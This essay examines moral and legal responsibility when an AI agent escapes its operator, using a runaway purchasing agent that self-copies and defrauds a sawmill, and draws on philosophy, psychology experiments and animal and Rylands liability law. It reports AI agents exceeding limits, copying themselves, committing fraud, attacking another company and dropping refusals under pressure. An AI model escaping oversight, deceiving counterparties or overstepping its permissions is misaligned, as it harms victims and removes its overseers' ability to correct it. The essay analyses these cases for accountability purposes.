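The theorem applies only where people and AI systems influence one another in a loop. Each AI system in the loop gets a score between 0 and 1, which is the product of two others: how far it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Call the lowest score in the loop Λ. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that nobody in the loop can foresee certain outcomes with a probability above 1 − Λ. If the loop has n members, their shares can then add up to at most n(1 − Λ), which is less than 1 whenever

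Λ > 1 − 1/n.

They call this threshold the accountability horizon. For a group of three, it is about 0.67. If Λ is 0.7, each member can bear at most 0.3 of the responsibility, so the three together bear at most 0.9 and the remaining tenth belongs to nobody. In their hospital example, Λ is 0.175, so the problem does not arise. In their trading-agent example, it is 0.621, just below the threshold. They chose these values to illustrate the theorem. Their tests on 3,000 simulated groups check whether the model is consistent but not whether it describes real firms.

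The proof also assumes that each AI system's behaviour combines a human-guided part and an independent part, that the loop settles into a stable state, and that who influences whom does not change during the period in question. The theorem does not apply where influence runs in only one direction, however autonomous the AI is.

After March neither company is in a loop with the copy, because neither gives it instructions or sees what it does. The only loop is between the copy and the sawmill clerk who answers its messages. That loop has two members, so the threshold is 0.5, and a copy that no one supervises would presumably exceed it. (The scores are hard to apply, since they compare an AI with a supervisor and the copy has none.) But then only the copy and the clerk it deceived can have any responsibility for the fraud.

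This absurd result comes from how Tibebu and Shemtaga choose the outcomes. The theorem concerns outcomes that nobody outside the loop affects. To show that every loop has such outcomes, they argue that an outsider's action doesn't change how the members respond. But an outsider can affect the outcome without changing how the members respond. Opening a window changes a room's temperature without changing the thermostat's wiring. And the developer did shape how the copy responds, by training it. We could extend the period back to include the training and the escape, but then who influences whom would change partway through, and the proof requires that to stay fixed.

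The rules are also open to doubt. If someone puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins it, fires at a stranger and kills them, the second rule caps the shooter's responsibility at one sixth. The fourth rule leaves no room for pure accidents. It also treats responsibility as a fixed amount to be divided, although two people who together push a third off a bridge can each be wholly to blame. Tibebu and Shemtaga show that requiring the shares to add up to less than 1 only raises the threshold. They also accept that the impossibility disappears if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome. So the theorem gives no reason to think that nobody is responsible for the fraud. It leaves out the decisions to train, sell and deploy the agent, and most of the evidence against the two companies concerns those decisions.

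### What the two companies knew and controlled

The table sets out those decisions, along with the escape and the fraud.

| Stage | Developer | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Chose the training and the tests. Knew from the 2026 incidents that such models may exceed their limits to finish a task. | Had no part in it, but could ask for the test results before buying. |
| Deployment | Decided whether customers could hold the model themselves, and what to warn them about. | Chose the agent's task, password and spending limit, and who would watch it. Knew it would handle money and deal with strangers. |
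| Escape | Probably knew nothing and could do nothing. | Had a record of the upload, which nobody read. Could have blocked it. |
| Fraud | Could not stop the copy. Could help others recognise it, if it knew of the escape. | Could not stop the copy. Could close its accounts and warn suppliers, if it knew of the escape. |

On these facts, the furniture maker deserves a good deal of blame. It handed out an administrator's password for convenience, and it ignored a record that would have shown what happened. How much blame the developer deserves depends on details the story doesn't give.

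Suppose the developer's tests showed the model copying itself in one run in a thousand, and the developer told customers to block large uploads. Sparrow would say that this warning transfers responsibility to the customer, and most of it probably does transfer. But a warning only helps a customer who can act on it. A carmaker that sells a car whose brakes sometimes fail is still responsible even if it discloses the defect deep in the manual. If the developer instead kept the test results to itself, the customer has a partial excuse and the developer has none. Anthropic faced a choice of this kind when it decided which version of Mythos 5 to release.

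Finally, suppose the developer tested thoroughly and found nothing, and the operator limited the password's access, capped spending and read the agent's logs, but the agent escaped through a flaw that nobody in the industry knew about. Then Matthias's conclusion is right, and nobody deserves blame for the fraud. Such cases are possible, but they depend on what people did before the escape, so we cannot infer one just from the fact that the copy was beyond control in November.

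### Warning, pursuit and repair

A firm that has lost control of the copy can still reduce the harm it does. The furniture maker cannot stop the copy in November, but it can phone its suppliers to warn them, and one call might have saved the sawmill's oak. If someone at the firm finds the upload in April and keeps quiet to avoid embarrassment, the firm is to blame whether or not it is also to blame for the password, because it knew of the danger for seven months and could have reduced it.

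Developers and operators have a duty to warn others of an escape even if they were not careless. A driver whose well-maintained brakes fail on a hill still has to sound the horn. Each company should warn the people it is best placed to reach. The operator knows which suppliers the agent dealt with, and the developer knows which other customers run the model and need to hear how the copy got out. Because the full technical details might help thieves, the developer has reason to share those details with customers and hosting companies before publishing them.

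Pursuing an escaped copy is difficult because neither the operator nor the developer has a right to break into someone else's machine and delete it. The operator can cancel passwords, freeze accounts and follow the payments for the rented computer, and the developer may be able to tell investigators how to recognise its model, but they have to ask the hosting company or the police for help deleting the copy. If the hosting company keeps accepting payment from the copy after a credible warning, it begins to share the blame. The duty to pursue the copy presumably weakens as the chance of success falls, but passing on new information takes little effort, and that duty should last as long as the copy might survive.

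Repair includes an explanation as well as money. Even if the furniture maker was not at fault, there is a moral case for it to bear at least part of the sawmill's loss, because it benefited from a fast, cheap buyer and the sawmill never agreed to the risk. Whether the law should make it pay regardless of how careful it was is a question about strict liability. Repair also includes preventing a recurrence, since the original agent is still working on the firm's servers with the same password.

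### Whether blame fades

An escaped system might run for years, but time alone makes little difference to the responsibility of its developers and operators. If a builder leaves out the ties that hold a wall together and it falls on someone twenty years later, the builder is as much to blame as if it had fallen in the first week. The delay may even count against the builder, who had twenty years to warn someone.

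Later learning is a better reason for blame to fade, because it can change what explains the harm. If the copy commits fraud in November because it always put the order ahead of honesty, its training and instructions explain the fraud. They explain less of it if the copy learned to cheat from notes it took while dealing with swindlers over the summer. Matthias describes this as a transfer of control from the programmer to the environment. But the developer and operator knew that the agent would take notes and act on them, so they cannot excuse themselves by saying that it learned to cheat from others.

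The link between the original carelessness and each new harm weakens as the AI learns. Giving a purchasing agent free access to money was careless because the agent might cheat or overspend, so the fraud is the kind of harm that made it careless. Suppose that six years later the copy has retrained itself several times, works as a translator and libels a politician. The furniture maker's choice of password still helped to cause this, but a careful buyer of timber would not have been guarding against libel. The firm is still as much to blame for having been careless, but it is not to blame for the libel, or much less so. The developer of a general-purpose model has a weaker excuse, since it had reason to consider a much wider range of harms.

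Luck complicates the comparison. A second furniture maker might be just as careless but lose a copy that crashes within an hour. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether the firm whose copy went on to commit fraud deserves more blame than the lucky one, or only owes more to repair the harm. The same disagreement arises outside AI, as with two drunk drivers, only one of whom hits a pedestrian.

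Sparrow's comparison with parents suggests that the copy's makers should eventually bear no blame for what it does. But parents stop being responsible for what their children do because the children become adults who can answer for their own actions, not merely because they leave home and learn things their parents never taught them. If the copy never becomes able to answer for its actions, its makers cannot claim that it has taken over the responsibility from them.

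## Whether the system itself could be blamed

The copy that cheated the sawmill picked its victim, forged a proof of payment and resold the oak. We would blame a human buyer who did that. We can blame the copy only if it is a moral agent, and philosophers disagree about what makes something a moral agent. The two classical conditions for blame are control and knowledge, and arguments about machines are mostly about control. The requirements usually proposed for control are free will, the capacity to respond to reasons, consciousness, and values that nobody has tampered with. If all four are necessary, the copy is blameless if it lacks any one of them.

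### Free will

When a judge asks whether a defendant acted freely, the judge is not asking whether the defendant broke the laws of nature. The judge wants to tell someone who planned a crime from someone who did harm while sleepwalking. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, builds a definition on this everyday use. A being has free will if it meets three conditions:

- It is an intentional agent, acting on something like beliefs and desires.
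- It sometimes has more than one course of action open to it.
- Its beliefs and desires control what it does. When I raise my arm to vote, I would not have raised it without the intention to vote, and with that intention I would also have raised it in slightly different circumstances.

The copy forged the payment because it was trying to get the oak and had no money, so it seems to meet the first and third conditions. The second is harder, because the copy is a program, whose exact state may fix what it does next. List replies that what is possible depends on how finely we describe a thing. If we specify every number in the computer's memory, perhaps only one next step is possible. But if we say only that the copy is short of money and is trying to get oak, it might forge a payment, ask for credit or give up. List thinks the coarser description is the one that matters for choice, in people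 as well as machines. He also cites a survey in which almost 60% of professional philosophers said that free will is compatible with determinism.

List argues that we should attribute free will only where explaining something as a chooser works better than explaining it in other ways. A chess computer may seem to meet this definition, because it compares the legal moves and plays the one its program rates highest, but a fixed rule that leads from each position to one move explains its play just as well. Such a rule isn't practical for people, or perhaps for very complex AI systems.

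That answer seems to make free will depend on our ignorance, but the copy would not lose any freedom if engineers learned to predict the forgery from its weights. List can reply that a good explanation is only evidence of free will, much as a driving licence is evidence that its holder can drive.

Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, applies the same three conditions to two agents that combine a language model with memory and planning, and concludes that both meet them. One is Voyager, which plays the computer game Minecraft, and the other is an imaginary drone called Spitenik. Porter (2024), in *Moral Agency in Silico*, treats free will as a spectrum and argues that systems able to reason about themselves can have some degree of it without being conscious.

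Even if all this is right, free will alone would not make the system blameworthy. List thinks that animals can have free will in this sense, but nobody blames a fox for choosing one hen over another. He holds that free will is necessary for moral responsibility but not sufficient, and The Debrief reports that Martela holds the same view. List says that responsibility also requires moral cognition, the ability to think about right and wrong. Escape has little to do with any of this, since Voyager meets the conditions for free will without having escaped.

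### Responding to reasons

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza give an account of the control that blame requires. Roughly, the process that leads to a person's act must allow them to recognise reasons in an understandable pattern, including some moral reasons, and in at least one possible situation a good reason would have led them to act differently. A shoplifter who would stop if a guard were watching can react to reasons. But if fear of guards were the only reason they could recognise, the account would treat them more like a dog than an ordinary thief, because they could not recognise moral reasons.

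Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, denies that algorithms respond to reasons. She says you can only program an algorithm, not persuade it. Suppose a robot offers to carry a woman's heavy shopping. For Véliz, the woman's struggle is only an instruction to the robot, not a reason, because nothing matters to the robot. Algorithms also cannot judge whether their task is worth doing. Expensive, low-quality American colleges use them to find poor people who might enrol, and the algorithm cannot object that the degree is nearly worthless.

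Some of this is out of date. People now change what language models do by arguing with them in ordinary English, and one of OpenAI's agents left the message board without being told to, after judging the activity there unethical. Véliz's distinction between a reason and an instruction holds up better. In Anthropic's replays, Opus 4.7 obeyed a note that prohibited access but gave almost no weight to evidence that the business was real, though that evidence alone would have stopped a decent person.

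A system that responds to reasons inconsistently might still be blameworthy, because we blame people for failing to respond to reasons when they could have done so. We usually judge whether they could have by looking at what they do in similar cases. Current models give some reason to doubt that they could, since a reminder that stopped Mythos 5 became much less effective within three steps. A person who stopped following a rule that soon after being reminded of it might have a partial excuse, as someone with a failing memory does.

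Escape could make such a system behave worse without reducing its ability to respond. The models responded best to clear prohibitions from the people in charge, which an escaped copy no longer receives.

### Whether an optimising system can follow norms

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that better training could never solve this problem. A norm, in Sarma's sense, is a standard that applies even in situations no rule foresaw, such as not asserting things without evidence. The argument goes roughly as follows:

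1. To be governed by norms, a system must treat some limits as not for sale at any price, and must be able to halt when it is about to cross one.
2. Developers train language models with rewards, which turn accuracy, politeness, safety and everything else into a single number.
3. A system whose every step is "exhaustively determined" by maximising such a number will trade away any limit for enough of something else. It also never truly halts, because it always moves to the option with the highest score.
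4. Such a system therefore cannot be governed by norms, and no responsibility can fall on it.

For example, if accuracy is worth 100 points, the system will give it up for 101 points of user satisfaction. Sarma contrasts this with a pilot whose instruments contradict one another in a storm. An autopilot would keep calculating, but the pilot stops relying on the calculation because continuing is not an option.

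The third step may be true of the systems it describes, but a trained language model does not seem to be one of them. Developers use reward during training to adjust the model's weights. Afterwards the model uses those weights to calculate how likely each possible next word is, and the software picks one. This process does not require calculating how much reward an answer would earn. A model could have learned to pursue reward, but that would not show that every system trained this way does so.

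Sarma's own defence of human beings supports the same point. Natural selection also favoured a single quantity, reproductive success, yet people can follow norms. Sarma explains that evolution built mechanisms that now run by their own logic and do not track reproductive success. If this defence works for people, it is hard to see why it could not also apply to a trained model. Guide dogs are a more modest example. Trainers reward them with treats and praise, but a good guide dog refuses to walk into traffic even when its owner orders it forward. The dog may not understand any norm, but its training has given it a limit that orders do not override.

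Sarma also points out that current models flatter users, invent legal cases, and drop their refusals when a request is worded cleverly enough. These failures are good evidence that many of the models' present limits give way under pressure. They are much weaker evidence that an AI could never be responsible for what it does, because people flatter and give in too. Sarma says that people who do so are failing to use a capacity they have, whereas models lack the capacity. But Sarma also holds that outside observation can establish only that the capacity is absent, so even holding firm in every test would not show that a model had it.

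Blame does not seem to require absolute limits, either. Suppose an official would take a bribe only if it came to at least a million pounds. If someone offers him a million and he accepts, we blame him. Most of us would blame him even if there were nothing in his life he wouldn't give up for enough money.

Sarma leaves open whether a system combining an optimiser with some other component could respond to norms. The evidence so far leaves it just as open whether an ordinary language model could.

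### Consciousness

In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person and behaves in the same way, but has no experiences. Véliz asks whether such a being could be a moral agent. A moral zombie could give to charity or betray a friend, but it would feel no pleasure at the first and no guilt about the second. She considers algorithms a partial real-life version. Her argument is:

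1. A moral agent has to understand what it means to hurt someone.
2. Nobody can understand this without having felt pain.
3. Algorithms feel nothing.
4. Algorithms are therefore not moral agents.

Véliz says that without feelings, a system's values are only items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights. She admits she cannot prove that algorithms feel nothing, but she cannot prove that about rocks either, and she thinks the burden of proof lies with anyone who says that algorithms feel.

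In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) argues that a being without experiences could have everything that moral agency requires: the ability to act, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding. Action requires beliefs, such as the belief that Switzerland is a country, which leads a woman to pack her passport for Zurich. Having that belief does not feel like anything. Someone can also want a marker to write on a whiteboard without any feeling of wanting. Some moral concepts, such as equality and democracy, do not seem to involve feelings either. Toddlers have plenty of feelings but are not moral agents, because they lack moral concepts.

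Pain is the hardest case for Semler's side. Suppose a man who has been blind from birth shines a torch into a driver's eyes to make her crash. He is to blame because he knows what dazzling does, even though he doesn't know what it is like to be dazzled. Véliz could answer that the man does know what it is like to be hurt, so the example shows only that a moral agent need not have felt the particular thing it inflicts.

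A being with no feelings could still know that people will give up almost anything to end severe pain. It could predict what would hurt someone better than most of us can. Véliz would say that it still did not understand why pain matters. If understanding why pain matters means knowing how pain feels, her second premise is true, but we need a further reason to think that blame requires such understanding. If it means something else, we need a reason to think that only a being with feelings can have it.

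Companies may be a precedent for responsibility without consciousness, but a limited one. Semler points out that even if a company has no experiences of its own, its members do. An escaped AI system would have no such members. If blame requires consciousness somewhere inside the agent, a company could meet that requirement while an escaped AI system might not, no matter who controlled it.

### A history of manipulation

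Hakli and Mäkelä argue in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* that even if engineers gave a robot free will, consciousness, moral understanding and everything else on the list, it might still not be responsible, because of how it got these things. Their main example comes from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and loves it. Her colleague Beth has thought carefully about her life and prefers a more varied one. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he secretly hires brainwashers who replace Beth's values with Ann's. Beth now works twelve hours a day and loves it, and she endorses her new values whenever she reflects on them. Mele says that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although their minds are now alike in every relevant respect.

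In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2019) argue that a robot resembles Beth. Learning does not change this, because a robot needs an aim before it can learn anything, and its engineers have to supply that aim. The robot cannot get rid of the aim, and everything it learns later develops from it. Hakli and Mäkelä add that robots that cannot be moral agents cannot be partly responsible either.

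Unlike a robot, Beth had values of her own and lost them. Mele anticipated this difference. He imagines a devil who creates a person with certain values already fixed, and he says those values are compelled even though the devil overrode nothing. This extends the argument to robots, but it may also apply to humans, since nobody chooses to be born with an aversion to pain and few people could get rid of it. Hakli and Mäkelä accept that the source of a compelled value need not be an agent, so they cannot reply that evolution is different because nobody planned it.

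They can reply that people can revise much of what they start with. They describe a soldier's son who absorbs his father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years of bloodshed he begins to doubt his work, goes through a crisis and becomes a peace activist. They ask whether we could even imagine this story about a robot. That was perhaps difficult in 2016. It is easier now that some AI agents have abandoned a project because they judged it wrong, although an agent that leaves a message board has changed far less than the mercenary.

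Could years of independence give an escaped system values of its own? Time alone would not be enough on this view. If Beth is still at her desk twenty years later, and still approves of her values only because the brainwashers made sure that she would, her case is the same as on the first day. So it depends on what the system does with the time. The runaway trading agent, which started with the aim of making money, could develop in several ways:

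- Its copies keep the same weights and add to their notes. They know more tricks, but their aim is still the firm's.
- They retrain themselves and keep whatever changes earn more money. This looks like self-improvement, but the firm's aim selects every change, much as Beth's implanted values decide the outcome of her reflections.
- Errors creep in as they retrain, and they end up caring about something else. Nobody gave them the new aim, but they did not choose it either.
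- They come to doubt that making money is worth the harm it does, and they retrain themselves to stop wanting it.

Only the last of these resembles the mercenary's story. A system that had revised its own aims would be hard to describe as its engineers' puppet, and Hakli and Mäkelä's argument would lose most of its force. Such a system might even have an advantage over us, since it could edit desires that we can't change. But the revision, not the escape, would remove the problem with its history, and a system could operate outside human control for a century without ever revising its aims.

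If engineered values rule out responsibility, they rule out praise as well as blame, which is awkward for developers who try to make their models good. A model trained to be honest would deserve no credit for telling the truth. Martela says in Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* that developers who instruct an AI how to behave pass their own moral convictions on to it. Parents also try to make their children honest, and we do not usually think this deprives the children of credit. The difference may be that a child can argue back and eventually reject what it was taught.

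### Punishing something that can be copied

When an agent causes serious harm, people look for someone who deserves to suffer for it. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher argues that robots will cause more of this harm as they take over more work. He thinks that robots do not deserve punishment, and that often their makers and users will not deserve it either. This can leave people wanting to punish someone when nobody deserves it, which he calls a retribution gap. The gap could lead people to pick scapegoats or lose confidence in the law, though he also sees an opportunity for those who want less retribution.

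A retribution gap is narrower than a gap in blame, since we can blame a murderer who has died even though it is too late to punish him. Sparrow argues that a machine cannot be responsible because it cannot suffer and so cannot be punished. That argument works only if beings must be punishable to deserve blame. According to Hakli and Mäkelä, Sparrow's view is that punishment must at least be conceivable. The dead murderer would meet that condition, but so would a machine that could suffer.

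A penalty can deter a system that does not suffer, provided the system predicts the penalty, changes its plans because of it, and is trying to protect what the penalty threatens. Deleting one copy of the furniture maker's agent may not deter the others if each is trying only to finish its own orders. Freezing their accounts might, because they cannot buy timber without money. A penalty can deter the copies even if they don't deserve it, just as an electric fence deters cows that have done nothing wrong.

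Reform is an odder idea. A thief who takes a course and comes to see why stealing is wrong has changed for reasons he can understand. With the copy, engineers could simply edit its weights until it stopped forging documents. That would make it safer, but it is what the dean did to Beth, and if brainwashing undermined her responsibility, editing the weights would undermine the copy's. Talking to the copy would treat it more like a moral agent, but nobody could be sure that the lesson would last. Someone who had kept an old version of the files could also undo either kind of reform in minutes.

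It is also unclear which copies to punish. Suppose the copy that forged the payment in November splits in two in December, and both resulting copies remember the forgery. If the original deserved punishment, it is hard to say why only one of them should get it. A copy that branched off in October has done nothing wrong. It would probably have forged the payment in the same position, but we do not punish people for what they would have done. Erasing a December copy's memory of the fraud would not obviously make it innocent.

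People would have to recapture an escaped system before they could reform or delete it. Freezing its accounts is one of the few penalties that would work from a distance. A fine would work too, but only if the system could own money, which raises the question of legal personhood.

### Two culprits for one harm

Even if the copy could deserve blame, that would not by itself reduce its makers' blame. Suppose a shopkeeper wants a rival's shop to burn down. He could use a timer and a can of petrol, but instead he pays a man who could easily refuse, and the man starts the fire. The man deserves full blame, because he knew what he was doing and nobody forced him. But the shopkeeper is just as much to blame as if he had used the timer. Blame is not a fixed amount to share out, because if it were, he could reduce his own share by hiring more arsonists.

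Carelessness works in much the same way. If a security guard goes home early and a burglar walks in through the unguarded door, the burglar is entirely to blame for stealing, but the guard is still to blame for leaving the door. The guard cannot defend himself by saying that burglars have free will, because he was hired to stop them. The two committed different wrongs that led to the same loss. The furniture maker, which was careless with its password, is in the guard's position.

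Compensation does divide among the parties. The sawmill lost £80,000 and should get that sum back only once, so whatever one party pays reduces what the others owe. People may expect one person's share of responsibility to reduce another's because they think of responsibility as a bill.

Waltermann, writing about legal responsibility, lists as a misconception the argument that we should not hold AI systems responsible because others would then "hide" behind them. The fear is reasonable as a prediction, since a company in trouble will blame anyone it can, but it is not a good reason to think the company would deserve less blame.

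A machine's moral agency could help its makers in one way. If I give my cheque book to an accountant with an excellent record and she robs me, I am less to blame than if I had given it to a toddler and lost the money. Similarly, someone with good reason to think an AI system is honest may be less careless in trusting it. That person is less to blame because it was reasonable to expect honesty, not because part of the blame moves to the machine. This would not help the furniture maker much, because the incidents of 2026 gave anyone running such an agent plenty of reason for caution.

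### How people divide responsibility in experiments

Psychologists have found in experiments that people readily blame AI when something goes wrong, and sometimes blame it more than a person for the same error. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) suspected that people would judge differently when a human and an AI worked as a team.

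They ran four online studies with 1,801 English speakers. Participants read about a two-member team at a lender that had made a mistake while processing loan applications, with no indication of which member was at fault. For some participants, the team was a person and an AI system, and for others it was two people. Participants then divided responsibility using sliders from 0 to 100, with higher numbers meaning more responsibility for a specified person on the team. In some versions that person was the participant, who had to imagine working at the lender.

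| Study | Participants | Mistake | Person judged | Score with an AI partner | Score with a human partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | discrimination | oneself | 48 | 41 |
| 2 | 602 | falsified finances | an employee | about 65 | 51 |
| 2 | as above | wrong file numbers | an employee | 65 | 54 |
| 3 | 296 | loans too big to repay | oneself | 59 | 48 |
| 4 | 601 | discrimination | someone called Jo | 64 | 55 |
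| 4 | as above | discrimination | oneself | 56 | 45 |

People consistently held the human more responsible when the partner was an AI system, even when they were judging themselves. The effect ranged from about 0.25 standard deviations in the first study to about 0.7 for the falsified finances. The seriousness of the mistake made no significant difference.

Nyilasy and colleagues think this is because people see AI as less autonomous, meaning less free to act independently. In the second study, ratings of autonomy statistically accounted for about 5 points of the 12-point difference in scores. Participants in the fourth study also thought the AI had less of a mind than a human colleague, but this did not explain how they divided responsibility. Any threat that participants in the third study felt to their self-worth did not explain the division either.

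The researchers did not register their plans in advance, and every scenario was about loans. The sliders also made responsibility a fixed sum, so participants who thought both members of the team were fully responsible, like the shopkeeper and the arsonist, could not say so. Participants may not all have understood "responsible" in the same sense.

The results may not apply to a system that has escaped. An AI system in a lending team has a colleague who could presumably overrule it, whereas nobody was in that position with the furniture maker's copy. If people hold AI less responsible because they think it lacks autonomy, they might hold a runaway system much more responsible. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest testing whether the effect reverses when an AI system has broad authority of its own.

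None of this shows how people ought to divide responsibility. Nyilasy and colleagues say that participants should have split the blame evenly, since they had no reason to suspect either member of the team. That is sensible for two people. But if the AI system could not be a moral agent, it deserved no blame, and participants who gave the employee 65 points still gave the machine 35 too many. If it was a moral agent, both members might have deserved full blame. Asking more participants would not settle whether it was one, though it might help predict who will get the blame in practice. At the furniture maker, that could easily be the clerk who worked beside the agent every day, even if someone else gave it the password.

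## How law has treated escaped animals, dangerous things and slaves

The sawmill that lost its oak may care more about who will pay than about who deserves blame. Because liability can exist without blame, a court could decide who pays without deciding whether the runaway copy is a moral agent. Courts have dealt with comparable cases involving bears, boar, floodwater and enslaved people for more than two thousand years. Some of the old rules ended a keeper's liability once he lost control, while others made him liable because he had lost it.

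### The escaped bear

In Rome, the owner of a four-footed animal that did damage had to pay for it or hand over the animal. The rule came from the Twelve Tables, the city's earliest written laws, and it applied whether or not anyone was at fault. The jurist Ulpian explained that an animal cannot do wrong because it is "deficient in reason" (*The Digest or Pandects*, trans. Scott, 1932).

Ulpian made an exception for wild beasts. If a bear escapes and does damage, nobody can sue its former owner, because he stopped owning it when it escaped. Anyone who then kills the bear may keep the carcass.

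His first reason was that wild beasts are naturally fierce. The action was for animals that behaved out of character, such as a horse that kicks someone who pats it, and it is in a bear's nature to maul people. His second reason was that liability followed ownership. The victim sued whoever owned the animal at the time of the lawsuit, even if somebody else had owned it on the day of the damage, and a bear loose in the woods had no owner.

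The *Institutes*, a textbook that the emperor Justinian issued for law students, says that a captured animal stops belonging to its captor once it has "recovered its natural liberty", in the translation in the Ames Foundation's *Glossators*. This happens when the captor loses sight of the animal, or can still see it but would find it difficult to chase. The medieval commentator Accursius took "difficult" to mean "impossible", but the editors of a 1604 edition disagreed and left the matter to the judge. The disagreement would matter for a firm that needed a year to find and delete all the runaway copies of its AI, because the pursuit would be difficult but not impossible.

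The bear's victim may have had other remedies. Jackson (1978), in *Liability for Animals in Roman Law*, lists a separate edict on dogs and certain wild animals, and notes that scholars disagree about whether the ordinary action ever covered wild animals. Ulpian says a handler could also be liable for his own carelessness if his dog broke loose when another person could have held it more securely, but he does not say whether this applied to a careless keeper of bears.

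A company whose agent had escaped would benefit from the bear rule, because it would owe less the more completely it lost control. But the rule depends on natural liberty, meaning that a bear lived free before someone caught it and returns to that life when it escapes. An AI agent has no such life to return to, because its developer made it. The furniture maker also had not lost its agent, since the original was still buying timber on Monday morning.

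### Strict liability for wild animals

Modern common law nearly reverses the Roman rule. The law professors Angela Fernandez and Justin Marceau, in a commentary quoted by the University of Toronto Faculty of Law (2024), write that a captor whose wild animal escapes generally stays liable for the damage it does but may lose ownership of it, especially if it joins a wild population.

Many American courts follow the Restatement of Torts, an unofficial summary of the law on civil wrongs. Section 507 makes the keeper of a wild animal liable for harm that results from a dangerous tendency typical of its kind, even if he took the greatest possible care to confine it. The usual reason is that he brought into the area a danger not normally found there. But under the traditional action, as Ireland's Law Reform Commission explains, the keeper of a tame animal is liable only if he knows it has a vicious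 tendency.

Strict liability covers only some of the harm an escaped animal causes. The Illinois Courts' *Animals* (2003), a set of jury instructions, limits it to dangers characteristic of such an animal or that the keeper has reason to know about. *Byram v. Main*, a Maine case about a domestic animal on a fast road, gives the example of an escaped bear asleep on the highway. If a car hits the bear, the keeper is not strictly liable, because a fallen tree would have done the same damage.

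Whether a keeper remains strictly liable after an animal escapes depends mainly on whether the animal is native to the area. Section 508 of the Restatement exempts the keeper of a native animal that has escaped and returned to the wild. The English legal writer Percy Winfield suggested that liability for a foreign animal should last until someone else takes permanent control of it. The Supreme Court of New Hampshire cited this suggestion in *King v. Blue Mountain Forest Association* (1956), a dispute over wild boar.

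The boar came from Germany's Black Forest to a fenced hunting park of about 25,000 acres. From 1938 some escaped and bred, and in 1954 boar damaged the land and crops of two neighbours, who sued the park. New Hampshire's judges had long preferred to require proof of negligence, so the court declined to adopt section 507 as a general rule. But the state did hold farmers strictly liable when their livestock trespassed, and the court thought it would be strange to treat the owner of boar more leniently than the owner of cows, so it let the trespass claim go ahead. It also held that the park could be liable for boar born after the escape, which belonged to the park under an 1895 law.

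The neighbours could also rely on a 1949 statute, now in the New Hampshire General Court's *Chapter 467*. Anyone who had brought boar into the state and failed to prevent their escape had until 1 April 1950 to capture or kill the animals and their offspring at their own expense. After that, they had to pay for any damage the remaining boar did.

The park still owns the escaped boar. New Hampshire Fish and Game's *Feral Swine in New Hampshire* describes them as private property and tells hunters to get the park's permission before shooting one. According to Valley News (2025), local hunters have shot the boar freely for three generations and find this very funny. Under Roman law, an escaped wild animal no longer had an owner, so the hunters could have kept the carcass, but the neighbours could not have sued anyone for damage.

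The runaway trading agent is more like a German boar than a native deer, because it has no wild population to rejoin. Its copies are like the boar's offspring. A statute modelled on New Hampshire's would cover both whoever introduced the system and whoever owned it, so it could apply to the developer as well as the operator. If thousands of ownerless agents were already running on the internet, one more escape would add less to the danger, and developers might ask for the exemption that covers deer.

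The comparison with wild animals is weakest on what behaviour is typical of the kind. People know roughly how bears behave, but AI agents vary a great deal from one model to the next, as Anthropic's simulations of its incidents showed. The rule for tame animals may fit better, because it depends on what the keeper knew about the particular animal. A developer whose own tests showed a model breaking out of its limits would find it hard to claim ignorance of the risk.

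### Rylands v Fletcher

The defendant in the English case of *Rylands v Fletcher* was liable because water escaped from his reservoir, whereas the bear owner's liability ended when the bear escaped. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) recounts the case and applies it to AI. Rylands, who owned a cotton mill, had a reservoir dug on a site with five blocked mine shafts. Nobody realised that the shafts were badly filled or that they connected with Fletcher's mine. Water broke through in 1860 and again in 1861, and Fletcher had to close the mine. In 1868 the House of Lords decided that Rylands had to pay, although he had not known about the connection.

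Under the rule, a person who, for his own purposes, brings onto his land and keeps there "anything likely to do mischief if it escapes" does so at his own risk and must pay for the damage that naturally follows from an escape. Later judges softened the rule by requiring that the defendant could have foreseen the type of harm, though not how it would come about. English courts now use it mainly for isolated escapes from land. Courts in some American states never liked the rule. In the boar case, the New Hampshire court quoted a scholar's remark that it had met with "a triple bath of ice water" in that state.

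The blog considers whether English courts might extend the rule to cases like the attack on Hugging Face. An AI agent that can conspire with other agents is surely likely to do mischief if it escapes. Nobody can easily see how such a system reached its decisions, so a victim may be unable to prove what went wrong, let alone that someone was careless. But the blog expects the courts not to extend the rule, because the victims of most of the reported incidents could sue for negligence. Some of the other victims might be able to sue for interference with their goods.

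The blog also suggests that OpenAI may not have been negligent the first time if it could not reasonably have spotted the flaw its agents used, just as Rylands did not know about the old mine workings. But by OpenAI's own account, its staff had seen warning signs weeks earlier and let the testing continue. That makes a negligence claim stronger and an extension of *Rylands* less necessary. The extension would matter most if an agent escaped even though everyone had been careful, because somebody might still be liable under *Rylands*.

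The closest American rule is section 20 of the third Restatement, reproduced in Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability*. It imposes strict liability for physical harm from abnormally dangerous activities, which are uncommon and carry a highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care. The rule would not help the sawmill much, because losing oak to a forged receipt is not physical harm in the ordinary sense, and the furniture maker could argue that many firms now use purchasing agents.

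Floodwater also differs from AI in how it does damage. It runs downhill onto whoever is below, whereas OpenAI's agents targeted Hugging Face. A flood drains away, but a runaway copy of an AI may go on doing harm for years. *Rylands* is about neighbouring land, so it is a poor guide when a program moves between rented computers a thousand miles apart.

### Dogs, wolves and pythons

Jordi Weinstock, who teaches law at Harvard, has proposed sorting AI agents as we sort dogs and their wild relatives. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf*, Weinstock rates agents on domesticity, which means how far a responsible party owns and controls them, and on dangerousness. This gives four types:

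| | Has an owner in control | Has no owner in control |
|---|---|---|
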